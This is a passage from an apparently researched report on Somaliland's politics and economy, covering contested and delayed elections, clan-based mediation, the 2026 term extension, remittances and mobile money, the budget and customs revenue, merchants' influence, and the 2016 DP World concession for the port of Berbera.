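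Foreign donors have objected to delayed elections, with limited success. In January 2017 eleven of them, including the United States and the European Union, protested against another postponement of the presidential vote, which was already almost two years overdue. They wrote in a *Statement by international partners to Somaliland* (2017) that the drought "should not be used as an excuse" for suspending democracy, and they refused to pay any extra costs. The government kept to its new timetable for the presidential election almost to the month, but the lower house, whose vote it had put off to October 2018, stayed in office for another four years.

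### Eighty votes in 2003

Egal died in May 2002, and his vice president, Dahir Riyale Kahin, succeeded him. Riyale belonged to the Gadabuursi, who are far fewer than the Isaaq, and he had not fought in the SNM. His main opponent in the election of 14 April 2003 was Ahmed Mohamed Silanyo of Kulmiye, an Isaaq who had led the SNM for much of the 1980s.

The commission gave Riyale 205,595 votes and Silanyo 205,515. The margin was 80 votes, less than 0.02 per cent of those cast, so ordinary counting errors could have decided the presidency. Kulmiye accused UDUB of stuffing ballot boxes and took its case to the Supreme Court, which ruled for Riyale. Some of Silanyo's supporters wanted him to set up a rival government. This was a serious proposal, because less than ten years earlier opponents of Egal had declared his government illegitimate and gone to war with it.

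Silanyo accepted the ruling. There were small demonstrations, and Riyale took office. Fear of another war must have weighed heavily with Silanyo, but he could also look ahead to the first election for the lower house. In that election, in 2005, Kulmiye and UCID together won 49 of the 82 seats. Riyale's clan probably also made the result easier to accept, because a Gadabuursi president could not govern without Isaaq support and his victory did not put one Isaaq branch above another. Silanyo ran again in 2010 and beat Riyale by a wide margin, and Riyale left office.

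Waddani also backed down in 2017. It disputed Bihi's victory, then withdrew its complaint after episodes of violence. Its candidate, Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi, known as Irro, said he still rejected the result but was putting Somaliland's stability first. Crisis Group reported that by 2022 many in the opposition felt such restraint had gained them too little.

### Elders, merchants and courts in the 2022 dispute

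Somaliland has a hybrid political order, in which state offices and customary authorities govern together. The dispute that began in late 2021 shows how this system works and how it can fail.

President Muse Bihi Abdi's term was due to end in late 2022, with an election set for 13 November. The three parties' licences would expire on 26 December. Local council elections normally decided which parties received licences, but the last ones were held in 2021, before new associations could enter. Bihi wanted to hold a separate election for parties alone before the presidential vote. Waddani and UCID wanted the presidential vote first, because otherwise they might lose their licences and with them the right to run.

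State bodies were the first to try to settle the dispute over the elections. In January 2022 the Supreme Court accepted a party election in principle, but not a government amendment that would have reduced the existing parties to "transitional" status. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2022) explains that both sides could find something to like in the ruling. In March the electoral commission advised that it could manage only one election before November and that the presidential election had the clearer legal basis. Within months all its members had resigned under political pressure.

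On 9 June police broke up a Waddani protest in Hargeisa with tear gas, and gunfire wounded several people. The party called for protests across the territory two days later, but cancelled them when businesspeople and elders offered to mediate. The government agreed on 22 June to talks led by Guurti members and traditional elders. Registration of new associations opened five days later. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Stress Test for Somaliland’s Democracy* (2022) notes that this changed the situation while the mediators were still trying to get started. On 11 August security forces fired on demonstrators and killed at least five.

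That same month business leaders suggested holding both elections on one day. The lower house supported the idea, but the Guurti rejected it on legal grounds and Bihi also opposed it. In September a newly appointed commission moved the presidential vote to July 2023, according to International IDEA's *Somaliland’s election commission postpones presidential elections* (2022). On 1 October the Guurti extended Bihi's term by two years and its own by five.

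Clan interests help explain why neither side would yield. Waddani and UCID drew their core support from the two main branches of the Garhajis. The previous four presidents had come from the Habar Awal, the Habar Je'lo and the Gadabuursi, and Garhajis elders argued that their turn had come. They threatened to obstruct voting in their areas unless the parties agreed on an election calendar. No court could order the elders to cooperate, so any election date needed their consent as well as a legal basis.

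The opposition chose not to challenge the extension in court. Its leaders announced that from 13 November they would call Bihi only "the President whose term has expired", and in the same statement asked people to protect peace and unity (Somaliland Chronicle, *Somaliland Opposition Parties Declare Government’s Executive Branch as Illegal*, 2022). The three parties eventually agreed to hold the two elections together, as the business leaders had proposed in August 2022. Voters went to the polls more than two years after that proposal.

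### How an incumbent lost in 2024

In August 2024 Waddani and KAAH agreed that KAAH would support Irro for president in return for cabinet posts. KAAH was strong in the eastern regions, where many of the Habar Je'lo live. The Habar Je'lo had been allied with the Habar Awal in the winning coalitions of 2010 and 2017, so KAAH's decision probably took away much of the support Bihi needed. Two days before the vote, Bihi's vice president, Abdirahman Saylici, announced he would vote for Irro.

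The authorities gave each party its own campaign days so that rival crowds would not meet in the street. On election day, 13 November, an international mission sent 28 observers from 13 countries to 146 of the 2,637 polling stations. They found that the election was mostly calm but that many voters seemed to be under age. The government paid nearly 75% of the election's cost, according to an election commissioner.

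Irro received 407,908 votes and Bihi 225,519. Bihi's share of valid votes was 35.3%, not the 34.81% often reported. He received about 80,000 fewer votes than in 2017, although the total number of valid votes rose by 83,000. The De Facto States Research Unit blames prices, unemployment and Bihi's military response to the crisis in Las Anod, and adds that incumbents were losing all over the world that year. These explanations are plausible, but the change in clan alliances could also have contributed, and it would have hurt him even in a good economy.

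Bihi conceded quickly and invited Irro to the presidential palace. Silanyo, who had lost by 80 votes in 2003 and won in 2010, died while officials were still counting, and politicians from all sides attended his funeral. The Supreme Court certified the results on 27 November, and Irro took office in mid-December. His victory gave the Garhajis the presidency for the first time since Tuur left office in 1993. They had turned against the government after losing the presidency that year, whereas Bihi's side went into opposition.

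Turnout has fallen. The commission's preliminary estimate was 55%, and valid votes equalled 52% of the 1,227,048 registered voters, down from 65% in 2021 and 79% in 2017.

### Twenty-seven more months in 2026

Irro had promised to end the delays. Waddani's manifesto pledged elections on time, and at his first meeting with the electoral commission as president, Irro discussed preparations for the parliamentary and local vote of 31 May 2026, according to the Somaliland Presidency's *President Irro Reaffirms Commitment to Holding Elections on Schedule*.

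On 31 January 2026 the commission postponed that vote. Goth (2026) lists its reasons as drought, insecurity in several regions and a long political disagreement over voter registration. The commission asked for ten months to finish the register and renew its equipment. Irro warned in his annual address that delay endangered democracy and Somaliland's reputation abroad, but asked for the commission's timetable to "be respected". On 18 April he sent the commission's request to the Guurti.

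A Guurti committee then met the commission and the three parties. On 22 April the commission told the committee that about ten months would be enough if the money and the political decisions came in time, according to Saxafi Media's *Somaliland Elders Extend Parliamentary Terms, Igniting Dispute Over Election Timeline* (2026). Six days later, while Irro was in the United Arab Emirates, the Guurti voted for a 27-month extension. It kept independent journalists out of the building.

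No member of the Guurti voted against the extension. According to the Guurti's own statement, reported by Goth, 72 members voted in favour and the chairman did not vote. Saxafi Media reports 71 in favour out of 72 present. The extension moved the end of the lower house's term from 7 July 2026 to 7 October 2028, and the Guurti's own term now ends on 7 October 2029. News reports say the Guurti gained up to 39 months, counting from July 2026, but it had already given itself a term running into 2027, so it gained closer to 27 months.

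The statement gives three reasons: conflict in Sool, Sanaag and Awdal, drought after the spring rains missed some areas, and economic trouble caused by instability in the Middle East. It also says the eastern regions need peace and preparation before they can vote. That is a fair concern, because the 2024 election left out four eastern districts, and excluding them again would further weaken their tie to Hargeisa. But Somaliland does not control Las Anod, and the statement does not explain why the town would be ready to vote in October 2028 if it could not be ready by the spring of 2027. The commission had also taken drought and insecurity into account when it asked for ten months.

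Guleid Ahmed Jama, a human rights lawyer, argued that the Guurti has a conflict of interest whenever it extends the lower house's term. "You scratch my back, and I will scratch yours," he told Horn Diplomat. He also called on Irro to challenge the decision. Anonymous sources in Somaliland Current's *Inside Somaliland's 27-Month Election Delay* (2026) allege that the longer figure emerged suddenly from closed-door consultations, but they offer no documents and do not say who proposed it.

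Irro's record made the episode more awkward for him. In October 2022, as leader of the opposition, he had rejected Bihi's extension, and people now widely shared footage of him doing so. Somaliland Chronicle adds that as speaker of the lower house from 2005 to 2017, he had presided over three extensions of its term without calling any of them unconstitutional. That criticism is a little unfair, because Garowe Online's *Presidential term extension leads to mass protest in Somaliland* reports that he called the 2015 extension for President Silanyo illegal at the time, though he kept his own seat in a chamber whose term had also been extended.

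The extension took effect, and the lower house was still at work in October 2026, three months after its original end date. Horn Diplomat reported that its acting speaker wrote that month to congratulate his new counterpart in Ethiopia. Neither Irro nor a court is known to have changed the decision. In Hargeisa, the extension sharpened a quarrel on the city council, which removed the mayor in May and elected another from among its own members. Saxafi Media's *Wiiwaa Elected Hargeisa Mayor As Council Ousts Mooge* quotes analysts who call this a democratic milestone. That description is odd because residents had been due to elect a new council that same month. Irro has promised that his own term, which ends in late 2029, will not be extended.

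### Who is left out

Thirteen women stood for the lower house in 2021 and none won, so all 82 members elected that year were men. Voters had elected two women in 2005. The cabinet had at least two women among its 27 ministers in May 2026.

Clan politics is a large part of why women struggle to win seats. Candidates usually need the backing of their sub-clan's elders, who decide in assemblies that give women no formal voice. A sub-clan that can hope for only one seat may also doubt that a married woman, with ties to two clans, would serve it alone. Reserved seats would avoid this problem, and in 2019 the Institute for Security Studies reported that a new electoral law was needed to address the representation of women and minorities. The 2021 election went ahead without reserved seats for either group.

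The Gabooye are a minority whose members traditionally worked as smiths, leatherworkers and barbers. Other Somalis have looked down on those trades and often refused to marry into Gabooye families. The group stands outside the main clan lineages, so it had little to bargain with when clans were dividing the seats. Its members have never been reliably counted, so it is hard to say what a fair share would be. In 2021 one Gabooye candidate, Barkhad Jama Batuun, won a seat in the Hargeisa region with more votes than any other candidate in Somaliland. He became information minister in April 2026. His result suggests that many voters will cross clan lines for a candidate they like, though one seat in 82 is still little representation for the community.

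### Does clan bargaining keep the peace or protect incumbents?

The economist James Robinson praised the Guurti in his December 2024 Nobel lecture as an example of a state building new institutions out of its own traditions. There is good evidence for the peacekeeping part of that view. Opposition leaders had a plausible grievance and angry supporters in 2003, 2017 and 2022, but they did not go to war. Elders and merchants got the June 2022 protests called off. The Gadabuursi, who mediated at Sheikh in 1992, still often mediate when Isaaq sub-clans fall out, according to Crisis Group. Clan mediators have far more influence over armed men in the countryside than judges in Hargeisa do.

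But most of that work happened outside the Guurti. In 2022 the chamber rejected the compromise that the parties later adopted. Extensions contributed to unrest in both 2015 and 2022, and the one in 2015 led to protests in three towns and the arrest of at least thirty opposition figures. Crisis Group found the Guurti more deferential to the government than in the past. The chamber had already lost its neutrality once, in the war of 1994–96.

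The Guurti's extension of 2022 is partly defensible, because nobody knows what would have happened on a faster timetable. The commission's date for the 2022 presidential election was July 2023, and by then Somaliland was fighting a war at Las Anod. A vote during the war, with no agreement on which parties could take part, might have gone badly. This defence is much weaker for the lower house's sixteen years, or for 2026, when the commission had already allowed for the insecurity.

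Somaliland could keep the Guurti's role as a mediator and still limit its power to extend terms of office. Parliament could pass the law on choosing the Guurti that Article 58(1) requires, though the present members would have to approve the law that replaced them. It could also limit any extension to the time the electoral commission requests. In 2022 Crisis Group urged it to fix a date for choosing a new Guurti well before 2027. Choosing one would reopen the question of how many seats each clan deserves, which the conferences of the 1990s settled by negotiation, and there is still no census to help answer it. The present members inherited a division of seats that nobody has to defend in public.

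## How do the economy and the government pay their way?

Somaliland gets most of its foreign currency from relatives abroad and from selling live animals to the Gulf. The government takes little from either directly. Instead, it collects customs duties on the imported food, fuel and clothes that people buy with the money. Customs brought in about 73% of central government revenue in 2026, according to figures from a workshop in Hargeisa reported in *Somaliland’s Ministry of Finance and UNICEF Review Fiscal Space* (Saxafi Media, 2026).

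These duties have paid for an army, a civil service and most of the cost of the last election. They also make every government depend on the small number of merchants who import most goods. Researchers disagree about whether that dependence made the government more accountable to the public or mainly gave the merchants low taxes and protection from competitors.

### From the herder to the Gulf

A herder selling sheep takes them to a market such as the one in Burao and looks for a broker, or *dilaal*, often from his own clan. The broker finds a buyer, haggles over the price and vouches that the seller owns the animals. The broker is responsible if somebody else later claims them, so a buyer can deal with a stranger without much fear of buying stolen sheep. Exporters often buy on credit and pay only after they have sold the animals abroad, so brokers and herders bear part of the risk.

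Trucks take the animals to Berbera, where vets test them in quarantine. Ships then carry them to the Arabian Peninsula, mostly Saudi Arabia. Exporters then have money in Jeddah or Dubai, which they can use to buy rice, sugar and flour to sell at home, so the same families have often dominated both exports and imports.

Somaliland exported 3.8 million animals in 2024, 91% of them sheep and goats, according to official figures in *Somaliland 2025 Budget Analysis*, a report for a Hargeisa think tank (Yusuf, 2025). Nearly half the sheep and goats left in May and June. The pilgrimage to Mecca fell in mid-June that year, and Muslims slaughter animals for the feast that comes with it. Exports dropped from almost a million head in June to 142,000 in July. The total overstates what Somaliland's own herders sell, because many of the animals come from herds in Ethiopia.

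Depending so heavily on one buyer has been costly. In February 1998 Saudi Arabia banned livestock imports from the region after an outbreak of Rift Valley fever, a mosquito-borne animal disease that people can catch from infected blood and tissue. Exports through Berbera fell from nearly three million animals in 1997 to about one million in 1998. The Saudis lifted the ban in 1999. They imposed another in September 2000, after the disease had killed people in Saudi Arabia and Yemen, and kept it until November 2009. They imposed a third in December 2016 and relaxed it for the pilgrimage season.

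During the long ban, exporters sold to Yemen and the United Arab Emirates, and later sent animals to Saudi Arabia through Djibouti. They had fewer buyers and got lower prices, so herders had to sell more animals to buy the same amount of food. The government lost export fees, and it probably lost import duty too, because merchants had less foreign currency to spend. Eubank (2010), in *Peace-Building without External Assistance*, puts the government's annual budget at between $20 million and $40 million from 1999 to 2007, and the ban was in force for most of that time.

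Drought can do as much damage as a ban. In April 2026 President Irro told parliament that drought had badly hurt livestock, which he called the backbone of the economy, according to the speech text published by Oodweyne News (*Khudbad Madaxweynaha Jamhuuriyadda Somaliland Cabdiraxmaan Maxamed Cabdillaahi (Cirro) uu u jeediyey Labada*, 2026).

### How a remittance travels

Remittances are money that people abroad send to relatives at home. Suppose a nurse in London wants to send $200 to her mother in Burao. She pays the $200, plus a fee of a few per cent, to an agent of a money-transfer firm such as Dahabshiil, the largest Somali one. The agent enters her mother's name and phone number in the firm's system. The branch in Burao contacts the mother, checks her identity and gives her $200 from its own cash, often on the same day.

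The firm now has the nurse's money in London and $200 less in Burao. It pools the money its London agents collect and sends it through a bank, usually to Dubai. Importers in Somaliland earn cash at home but need to pay suppliers in Dubai, so they give their cash to the firm's branches, and the firm pays their suppliers. The nurse's $200 may therefore pay for rice, while her mother receives cash from a rice merchant's sales the week before.

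Dahabshiil can handle nearly all of a transfer through its own branches and people it trusts, but it needs a bank to move the bulk payment out of London. In 2013 Barclays, the last large British bank still serving the Somali firms, told about 250 money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. Barclays feared that criminals or terrorists could use the transfers, and American authorities had recently made HSBC pay $1.9 billion over money laundering and sanctions failures. Dahabshiil sued, and in November 2013 the High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. They settled in April 2014, and Barclays ended the service later that year. Dahabshiil found other ways to bank its takings and stayed in business. Neither the firm nor the government in Hargeisa had caused the decision, and the government had no central bank relationship with London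 through which to contest it.

Estimates of remittances vary widely. A 2009 Human Rights Watch report cited by Eubank put them at $200 million a year and export earnings at $180 million. Yusuf estimates remittances at about $1.2 billion a year, with $877 million arriving in the first nine months of 2024, up 10% on the year before. An annual $1.2 billion would be about half of Somaliland's GDP, which official statisticians put at $2.5 billion in 2023, and nearly enough to pay for its imports of $1.26 billion in 2024.

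The newer figure probably counts much more than family support. The same table records $1.75 billion of "remittances" leaving Somaliland in those nine months. Most of that must be merchants paying suppliers, because families in one of the world's poorest economies are not sending that much to relatives abroad. Yet the total is nearly twice the $948 million of imports that customs recorded in the same period. Some of the difference may be profits that merchants keep abroad or payments for goods that went on to Ethiopia. Importers may also be declaring less at customs than they pay for their goods, which would cost the government a lot of revenue.

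### Money on the phone

In 2009 Telesom, the biggest telephone company, launched a mobile money service called Zaad. A customer gives cash to a shopkeeper who acts as Telesom's agent, and the shopkeeper credits the customer's phone account. The customer can then pay anyone else on the network by typing a short code, even on a basic phone. Telesom charged nothing for these payments and kept the accounts in dollars.

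Paying by phone was much easier than using cash. The largest shilling notes were worth less than a dollar, so people carried them in bundles. Hardly anyone had a bank account or a card. Employers began to pay wages through Zaad, and once workers had money on their phones, shops had a reason to accept it. Telesom could offer free payments because the service kept customers on its network. Dahabshiil, which owns the rival phone company Somtel, later started a service of its own.

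The government has adopted mobile money too. In his April 2026 speech, as published by Oodweyne News, Irro said that soldiers could now receive their pay directly on their phones wherever they were. This should make it harder for officers to keep part of the money, though he did not give that as a reason.

Mobile money creates a serious problem for the government because people who save and pay in dollars have less need for shillings, which weakens the central bank's control over the money supply. In a single plan, Somaliland's Ministry of Planning and National Development lists the wider use of mobile money among the achievements of 2017 to 2021 and calls for a policy to reduce the use of dollars by 2027.

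### The Somaliland shilling

When Egal's government introduced the shilling in 1994, it needed a $5 million loan from merchants to print the notes, according to *State formation and economic development in post-war Somaliland*. This study of the business elite draws on 50 interviews and five focus groups from 2015 and 2016.

A government that issues its own currency can raise money without collecting customs duties. It can spend new notes before prices have adjusted to them, and the inflation that follows reduces the value of the notes people already hold. This appealed to Egal in 1994, when he had soldiers to pay and was about to go to war over Hargeisa airport. It works less well in an economy that already uses dollars, because people can get rid of their shillings when they expect prices to rise.

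The shilling averaged 8,660 to the dollar in 2023 and 9,000 in 2024, according to Yusuf. By November 2025 it had reached about 10,800, judging by the new budget's shilling and dollar figures. The central bank tries to slow the fall by selling dollars and taking shillings out of circulation, but its dollar reserves limit how much it can sell. Prices rose by 9.7% in 2024, mainly because of food, much of which Somaliland imports. The government was still trying to stabilise the currency in August 2026, according to *Somaliland Finance Ministry Reviews World Bank Projects, Tightens Fiscal Oversight* (Aidied, 2026).

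The gap between the official and market exchange rates also makes official budget figures hard to compare. The government set an official rate of 7,000 shillings to the dollar, which Yusuf uses throughout. The central government's 2024 budget was worth $361 million at that rate, but $281 million at the year's average market rate.

### The 2026 budget

The lower house approved the 2026 budget on 23 December 2025 (Somaliland Parliament, *Ansixiyay Miisaaniyadda Qaranka ee 2026*, 2025). The cabinet's draft came to 4.58 trillion shillings ($424.5 million), of which 2.87 trillion ($265.4 million) was for the central government (Somaliland Current, *Somaliland Council of Ministers Approves the 2026 Fiscal Year Budget*; dollar conversions from Duale, *Somaliland Cabinet Endorses Record $424 Million Budget for 2026*).

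Local governments get 12% of the total, and World Bank and African Development Bank projects get 17%. Somaliland Current lists the last 8% as donor agency budgets, while Duale lists it as state-owned enterprises. Duale is probably right, because the 2025 budget had a similar share, 7%, for bodies such as the water agencies and the central bank.

The budget is the largest in Somaliland's history in shillings, as officials said, but the central government's part is about 6% smaller than in 2024 when measured in dollars at market rates. The difference matters because the government and its employees buy so much from abroad. Staff costs were 62% of the central budget in 2025, so when the shilling falls, civil servants and soldiers bear much of the loss through lower real wages.

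The budget per person gives a rough idea of how much government Somalilanders can afford. The older figures come from Eubank, who used a population of 2 to 3.5 million. The newer ones use the central government budget, converted at the market exchange rate, rather than the total budget, which includes foreign projects that Eubank's figure left out.

| Period and population figure | Budget | Population | Budget per head |
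|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2007, smallest budget and largest population | $20 million | 3.5 million | $6 |
| 1999–2007, largest budget and smallest population | $40 million | 2 million | $20 |
| 2026, population that the president's office announced in 2024 | $265.4 million | 6.2 million | $43 |
| 2026, official yearbook for 2025 | $265.4 million | 4.8 million | $55 |
| 2026, sceptical estimate for 2022 | $265.4 million | 2 to 2.5 million | $106 to $133 |

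Nobody can say which of the current figures is right, but even the lowest is more than twice the highest earlier one. Inflation explains only part of the increase, since $20 in 2007 would buy about as much as a little over $30 today. The government has therefore become better at raising money, whatever the population is, but it is still very small. At $55 a head, it has about a dollar a week per person to pay for defence, courts, schools and hospitals.

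The finance minister said the budgets for 2022 to 2024 had run an average deficit of 11%, by which he probably meant that revenue fell short of the forecasts. Yusuf's figures for the first nine months of 2024 show revenue 10% below target and spending 17% below, which left a small surplus. The government cannot easily borrow abroad, so it has to cut planned spending when revenue falls short. The forecasts also need to be read with care, because Yusuf found several arithmetic errors in the 2025 budget, including one of about 3 billion shillings in the total for local governments.

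### Who pays and what the money buys

In the 2025 budget, customs posts were to collect $280 million of the central government's $368 million in revenue, at the official exchange rate. Berbera was to provide $176 million of this, or 48% of all central revenue. *State formation and economic development in post-war Somaliland* gives an earlier figure of over 70% for Berbera's share, so the government may have become less dependent on the port, though the two figures may not count the same fees. Most of the remaining customs money comes from posts in the west, on the routes to Ethiopia and Djibouti.

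Customs posts collect other charges as well as import duty, which is why taxes on international trade make up only 46% of revenue in the same budget. Taxes on income and profits bring in 3%. The planning ministry puts total tax revenue at 9.5% of GDP in 2021 and wants it to reach 15% by 2027. In December 2026 the finance ministry began training tax collectors to apply a revised revenue law, with support from the African Development Bank (Saxafi Media, 2026, *Somaliland Finance Ministry Launches Revenue Law Training*).

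Customs duty is easy to collect because officials only have to watch a few places, and goods cannot leave the port until somebody pays. Ordinary people bear much of the cost through higher prices, but most never deal with a tax collector. The government notices at once if a merchant refuses to pay, whereas a family that buys less rice because of the price has no comparable power. Customs revenue also falls when trade does, even if the drought or shipping crisis that reduced trade is raising the government's costs.

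The government collects its revenue very unevenly across the territory. In 2025 it expected to collect 53% in Sahil, the region around Berbera, and 34% around Hargeisa. It expected less than 3% from the three eastern regions of Togdheer, Sanaag and Sool combined, and only about 0.1% from Sool. Some of this gap exists because import duty is collected where ships unload, although people in Burao also bear the duty when they buy rice that came through Berbera. But because the government raises almost nothing directly in the east, it loses little money when people there refuse to deal with it, and so has little financial reason to offer them concessions.

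Security is the largest item of spending and took 38% of the central government's budget in 2025, or $140 million at the official rate. Education got 7%, health 5% and water 1%. The government was enlarging its forces that year, and Irro told parliament that 6,000 newly trained soldiers had joined.

The planning ministry admits that the fighting in Sool, delayed elections and cuts in foreign aid forced the government to move development money to security and voting. Only 1% of the 2025 budget went to fixed assets such as buildings and equipment. Businesses and people abroad fill some of the gaps. Eubank lists municipal water supplies, three universities and a maternity hospital in Hargeisa that relied on some mixture of fees, donations, company sponsorship and public subsidy.

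### Aid outside the budget

Somaliland has received foreign aid for most of its existence, but until fairly recently its government could not spend it. Donors paid charities and UN agencies, which ran their own projects, and none of the money appeared in the government's budget. Eubank cites estimates of between $30 million and $43 million in aid for 2002, about as much as that entire budget. Probably less than half was spent in Somaliland, with the rest going to offices in Nairobi, foreign staff and other overheads. By 2009 the government estimated the aid at $79 million a year.

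Donor projects grew from 3% of the national budget in 2024 to 12% in 2025. The 2025 budget lists ten projects worth $67.8 million, nine of them with World Bank money, and almost half the total was for electricity. The Bank cannot lend to Somaliland, so it pays for this work through its grants for Somalia. In 2026 the share for World Bank and African Development Bank projects rose to 17%.

Ministries can spend each grant only on a particular project, and they have trouble spending the money. In the first nine months of 2024, the government spent $6.5 million of the $10.8 million it had planned for World Bank projects, mainly because large purchases took so long. Taxes therefore still pay for the army and the civil service. By contrast, the federal government in Mogadishu expected foreign grants to provide about $828 million of its $1.37 billion budget for 2026, according to Dawan Africa's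 *Parliament Begins Review of Somalia's $1.37bn Budget Proposal*.

### Did the lack of aid make the government accountable?

Revenue bargaining is an exchange in which a government that needs taxes gives taxpayers a say in return. Taxpayers have some power even without a vote, because they can make taxes more expensive to collect by hiding goods, moving their business elsewhere or refusing to pay. A government has to offer them something unless it has enough aid or oil money to ignore that resistance.

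Eubank argues that this happened in Somaliland, where exclusion from aid had three effects. Merchants funded the government and used the influence this gave them to support peace, since they needed safe roads and a working port. Rival clans had to compromise because none could get outside funds to defeat the others. Most important, in his view, many people had good reason to fear another government like Barre's, and they could accept a new one more easily because it had no income of its own and would depend on their support.

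The best evidence concerns the merchants, who lent Egal's new government $6 million to $7 million in 1993, a large sum for an administration with annual revenue in the low tens of millions at most. They also gave food to militiamen who had handed in their weapons and helped pay for the new army and police. Isaaq businessmen based in Djibouti, who exported livestock through Berbera, paid for peace conferences after the fighting over the port. Local agreements from those years often protected freedom of movement, private property and shared access to water and pasture, all of which traders needed as much as herders did.

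The dispute over Berbera also fits the theory. During the 1992 war, the Issa Musa, who held the port, published an open letter saying they were ready to join a national economy and a national army but would never accept a special force and special rules for Berbera alone. The Sheikh settlement met that demand, so the government won its claim to the port's revenue by agreeing to treat the clans equally, at least on paper.

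*State formation and economic development in post-war Somaliland* describes a later example. In 2015 the government raised handling fees at Berbera, and merchants refused to accept the increase. The government backed down after five days because it could not do without the duties they paid.

Eubank tries to estimate how much difference aid would have made. From 1991 to 2004, the median country in sub-Saharan Africa received about $47 per person each year, in 2005 dollars. At that rate, a population of two million would have received $94 million a year, two to five times the government's actual revenue. A president with that much money would have needed the merchants much less.

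He acknowledges the limits of his argument. He reviewed other people's research and did no fieldwork or interviews. Few outsiders recorded the political discussions of the early 1990s, so he often had to infer motives from what people did. Nobody can know how Somaliland would have developed with aid. Working at a distance also led him into errors about the clans. For example, he treats the Habar Je'lo as part of the Habar Awal, which blurs the rivalries he wants to explain.

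His argument that aid would have let Tuur's government avoid a compromise in 1992 is also uncertain. Money might have helped Tuur recruit, but higher pay might not have persuaded his Sa'ad Musa troops to fight their fellow clansmen at Berbera.

The claim about public trust is the hardest to test. People may have accepted the government because it had no aid, because their elders had helped to choose it, or because they were tired of war, and these explanations are hard to tell apart without interviews from the time. The government had no control over aid, but Somaliland did not really develop without it, since donors were spending about as much as the government in 2002. That lack of control is enough for Eubank's argument about taxes, though foreign clinics and schools may have reduced the pressure on officials to provide their own.

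### What the merchants got in return

According to *State formation and economic development in post-war Somaliland*, Egal repaid merchants' loans with tax exemptions and gave the lenders a monopoly on trade between Berbera, Hargeisa, Ethiopia and Djibouti. They were therefore not simply taxpayers asking for better government. Eubank also acknowledges this problem, noting that smaller traders resented the big Isaaq merchants' hold over the livestock market.

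A loan that the government repays through tax exemptions is much like tax paid early. If a merchant lends $100,000, then imports goods free of duty until he has saved that amount, the government has only received its money sooner. The public loses when the exemption lasts longer than the debt, or when the lender also gets a monopoly and can charge more for rice. Eubank writes that the government had repaid the first loan by 2000. The privileges lasted longer, and the study found that large companies were still paying too little tax in 2015 and 2016.

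Its main example is Telesom, which paid $500,000 in tax in 2011. Telesom and Dahabshiil together had an estimated revenue of $66 million that year, compared with a government budget of about $81 million. There are no official figures for the companies' revenue, so nobody can calculate how much tax they should have paid. One interviewee said the budget would reach a billion dollars if five big companies paid their taxes in full. That cannot be right, because a billion dollars would have been over two-fifths of the economy even in 2019. But the low yield from taxes on income and profits in the 2025 budget suggests that the basic complaint is fair.

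The firms provided money in other ways. When Silanyo took office in 2010 and found the treasury empty, Telesom, Dahabshiil and several individual merchants lent his government $3 million. Telesom also renovated the presidential palace. Some officials think such contributions make up for low taxes. But a company decides when to make a gift and what it pays for, and can expect gratitude in return. Parliament has no say over these gifts, but it would if the same money were paid as tax.

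Big companies have also used their influence to block regulation. In 2010 the government wanted to make Telesom and Somtel connect their networks so that their customers could call each other. Telesom lobbied against the plan and failed, then turned to clan elders, who got it stopped. The elders suspected that the government was trying to help Somtel, whose owner came from the president's clan. At the time of the study, customers still could not call between the networks. In 2016 a bill to let foreign commercial banks operate in Somaliland failed after preachers in mosques cursed any member of parliament who might vote for it. The central bank could not supervise the existing banks properly because they would not show it their accounts.

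Elders and preachers had real support, so companies were not simply buying votes in these cases. Some interviewees also thought keeping foreign firms out helped preserve the peace. Others, especially young people looking for work, blamed the local firms' dominance for poor services and a shortage of jobs. Their complaint matters because revenue bargaining should give taxpayers a say, and these people pay duty on nearly everything they buy.

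The merchants' interest in peace was also less general than Eubank suggests. Egal used loans and port revenue to fund his campaigns against rival militias in 1994–96 as well as demobilisation, and he won over elders and politicians with handouts. Many of his lenders came from his own clan. A government that depends on one group of merchants may still be able to fight a war if those merchants expect to gain from it.

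Still, fighting usually hurts merchants, and customary law gives them another reason to prevent it, because rich members of a clan pay a large part of any compensation it owes for a killing. Rival militias may also attack their shops or take revenge on them personally. Businessmen helped mediate the dispute over a delayed election in 2009, and Telesom and Dahabshiil helped fund peace efforts in Sool in 2016, although the families behind the companies were not from the warring clans. In 2012 Dahabshiil dropped its plans for the cement factory at Berbera, at least for a time, when local elders and merchants objected so strongly that violence seemed likely.

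Eubank is therefore right that the need for revenue forced Somaliland's governments to make concessions, but most of the direct bargaining was with people who could lend millions or close the port. Some of what those people obtained, such as safe roads and an end to the fighting at Berbera, helped nearly everyone. But they also obtained tax exemptions and monopolies, which left other Somalilanders to face higher prices or go without services. Parliament could not bargain over some of the revenue. One development worker told the researchers that fees for cranes, forklifts and parking at Berbera had gone straight to the president's office since the 1990s, bypassing the finance ministry's accounts.

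## What did the Berbera port deal change?

In 2016 Somaliland's government agreed to let DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, run the port of Berbera for thirty years. The port was then Somaliland's main source of government revenue. DP World has since built a modern container terminal, which unloads ships much faster than the old port did. But the terminal operates at only about a quarter of its capacity, because most of Ethiopia's trade still goes through Djibouti.

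### Why Berbera needs Ethiopia

Somaliland's own population is too small to fill a large port. Ethiopia has more than 130 million people and lost its coast when Eritrea became independent in 1993. *Ethiopia's Red Sea Politics* (Terrefe, 2025) describes how Ethiopia came to rely on Djibouti. Assab, in Eritrea, still handled 85% of Ethiopia's foreign trade in 1994, but Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998 and the route closed. By the late 2000s, 95% of Ethiopia's imports and exports passed through Djibouti.

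Ethiopia pays about $1.5 billion a year to use Djibouti's port, according to one academic estimate, or $4 billion according to an Ethiopian official. Terrefe thinks the net cost is hard to calculate because Djibouti buys water and electricity from Ethiopia. Relying on one route is also risky. Floods in Djibouti left Addis Ababa short of fuel in March 2024. Ethiopia's development plan for 2015 to 2020 set a target of moving 30% of its trade through Berbera.

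### The 2016 concession

The two sides signed a framework agreement in May 2016, and DP World (2016) announced the concession that September. It runs for 30 years, with an automatic ten-year extension. A joint venture, 65% controlled by DP World, manages and invests in the port. The first phase was to add a 400-metre quay, a 250,000-square-metre yard and gantry cranes to a port that had no shore cranes.

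The announced total investment was "up to" $442 million in three phases, depending on port volumes. DP World therefore never promised the whole sum and could stop after the first phase if traffic was too low.

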